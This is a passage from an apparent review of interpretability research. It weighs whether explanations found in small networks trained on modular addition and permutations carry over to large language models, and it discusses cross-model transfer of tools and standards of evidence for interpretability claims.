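Success on toy networks may partly reflect the choice of tasks. Researchers chose modular addition and permutations because mathematicians had already described them and because training reliably produces networks that get every answer right. A network can solve such tasks by learning a compact rule, but predicting text also benefits from storing millions of loosely related facts, for which there may be no compact rule. Even toy networks are harder to explain than the best examples suggest. In the permutation study by Wu and colleagues, 45 of 100 networks departed from the proposed explanation, and ARC's 432-weight network still lacks an adequate explanation.

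This objection is strongest against transferring results. Knowing that a network adds numbers with waves does not help explain how a language model summarises a contract, and the finding did not even extend fully to subtraction. Results can sometimes move between large models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map between the internal values of two language models. With such maps they transferred tools, such as the pattern that controls refusals, across 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. How much of a tool's effect survived depended on the prompts used to fit the map, so even between large models the choice of inputs limits what carries over. The study offers no support for moving results from toy networks to language models.

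Methods have carried over better than results, since He and colleagues checked theirs on exact tables and then used it successfully on much larger models. But they chose clean tasks with short prompts and definite answers, so their success does not show that the method works on open-ended requests.

Standards of evidence depend least on the size of the network. Researchers can still commit to their claims in advance, as with ablations, and measure how often their method accepts claims known to be false. Precision matters more for large models because there is no complete table of inputs and outputs against which to check a vague claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that terms such as "circuit" and "feature" can refer to different quantities and interventions, which makes findings hard to compare. It also describes a move towards "pragmatic interpretability",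 in which researchers aim to improve measurable proxies instead of explaining behaviour. This may produce useful tools sooner, but, as with any sampled test, an improvement on the tested prompts may not carry over to other prompts.
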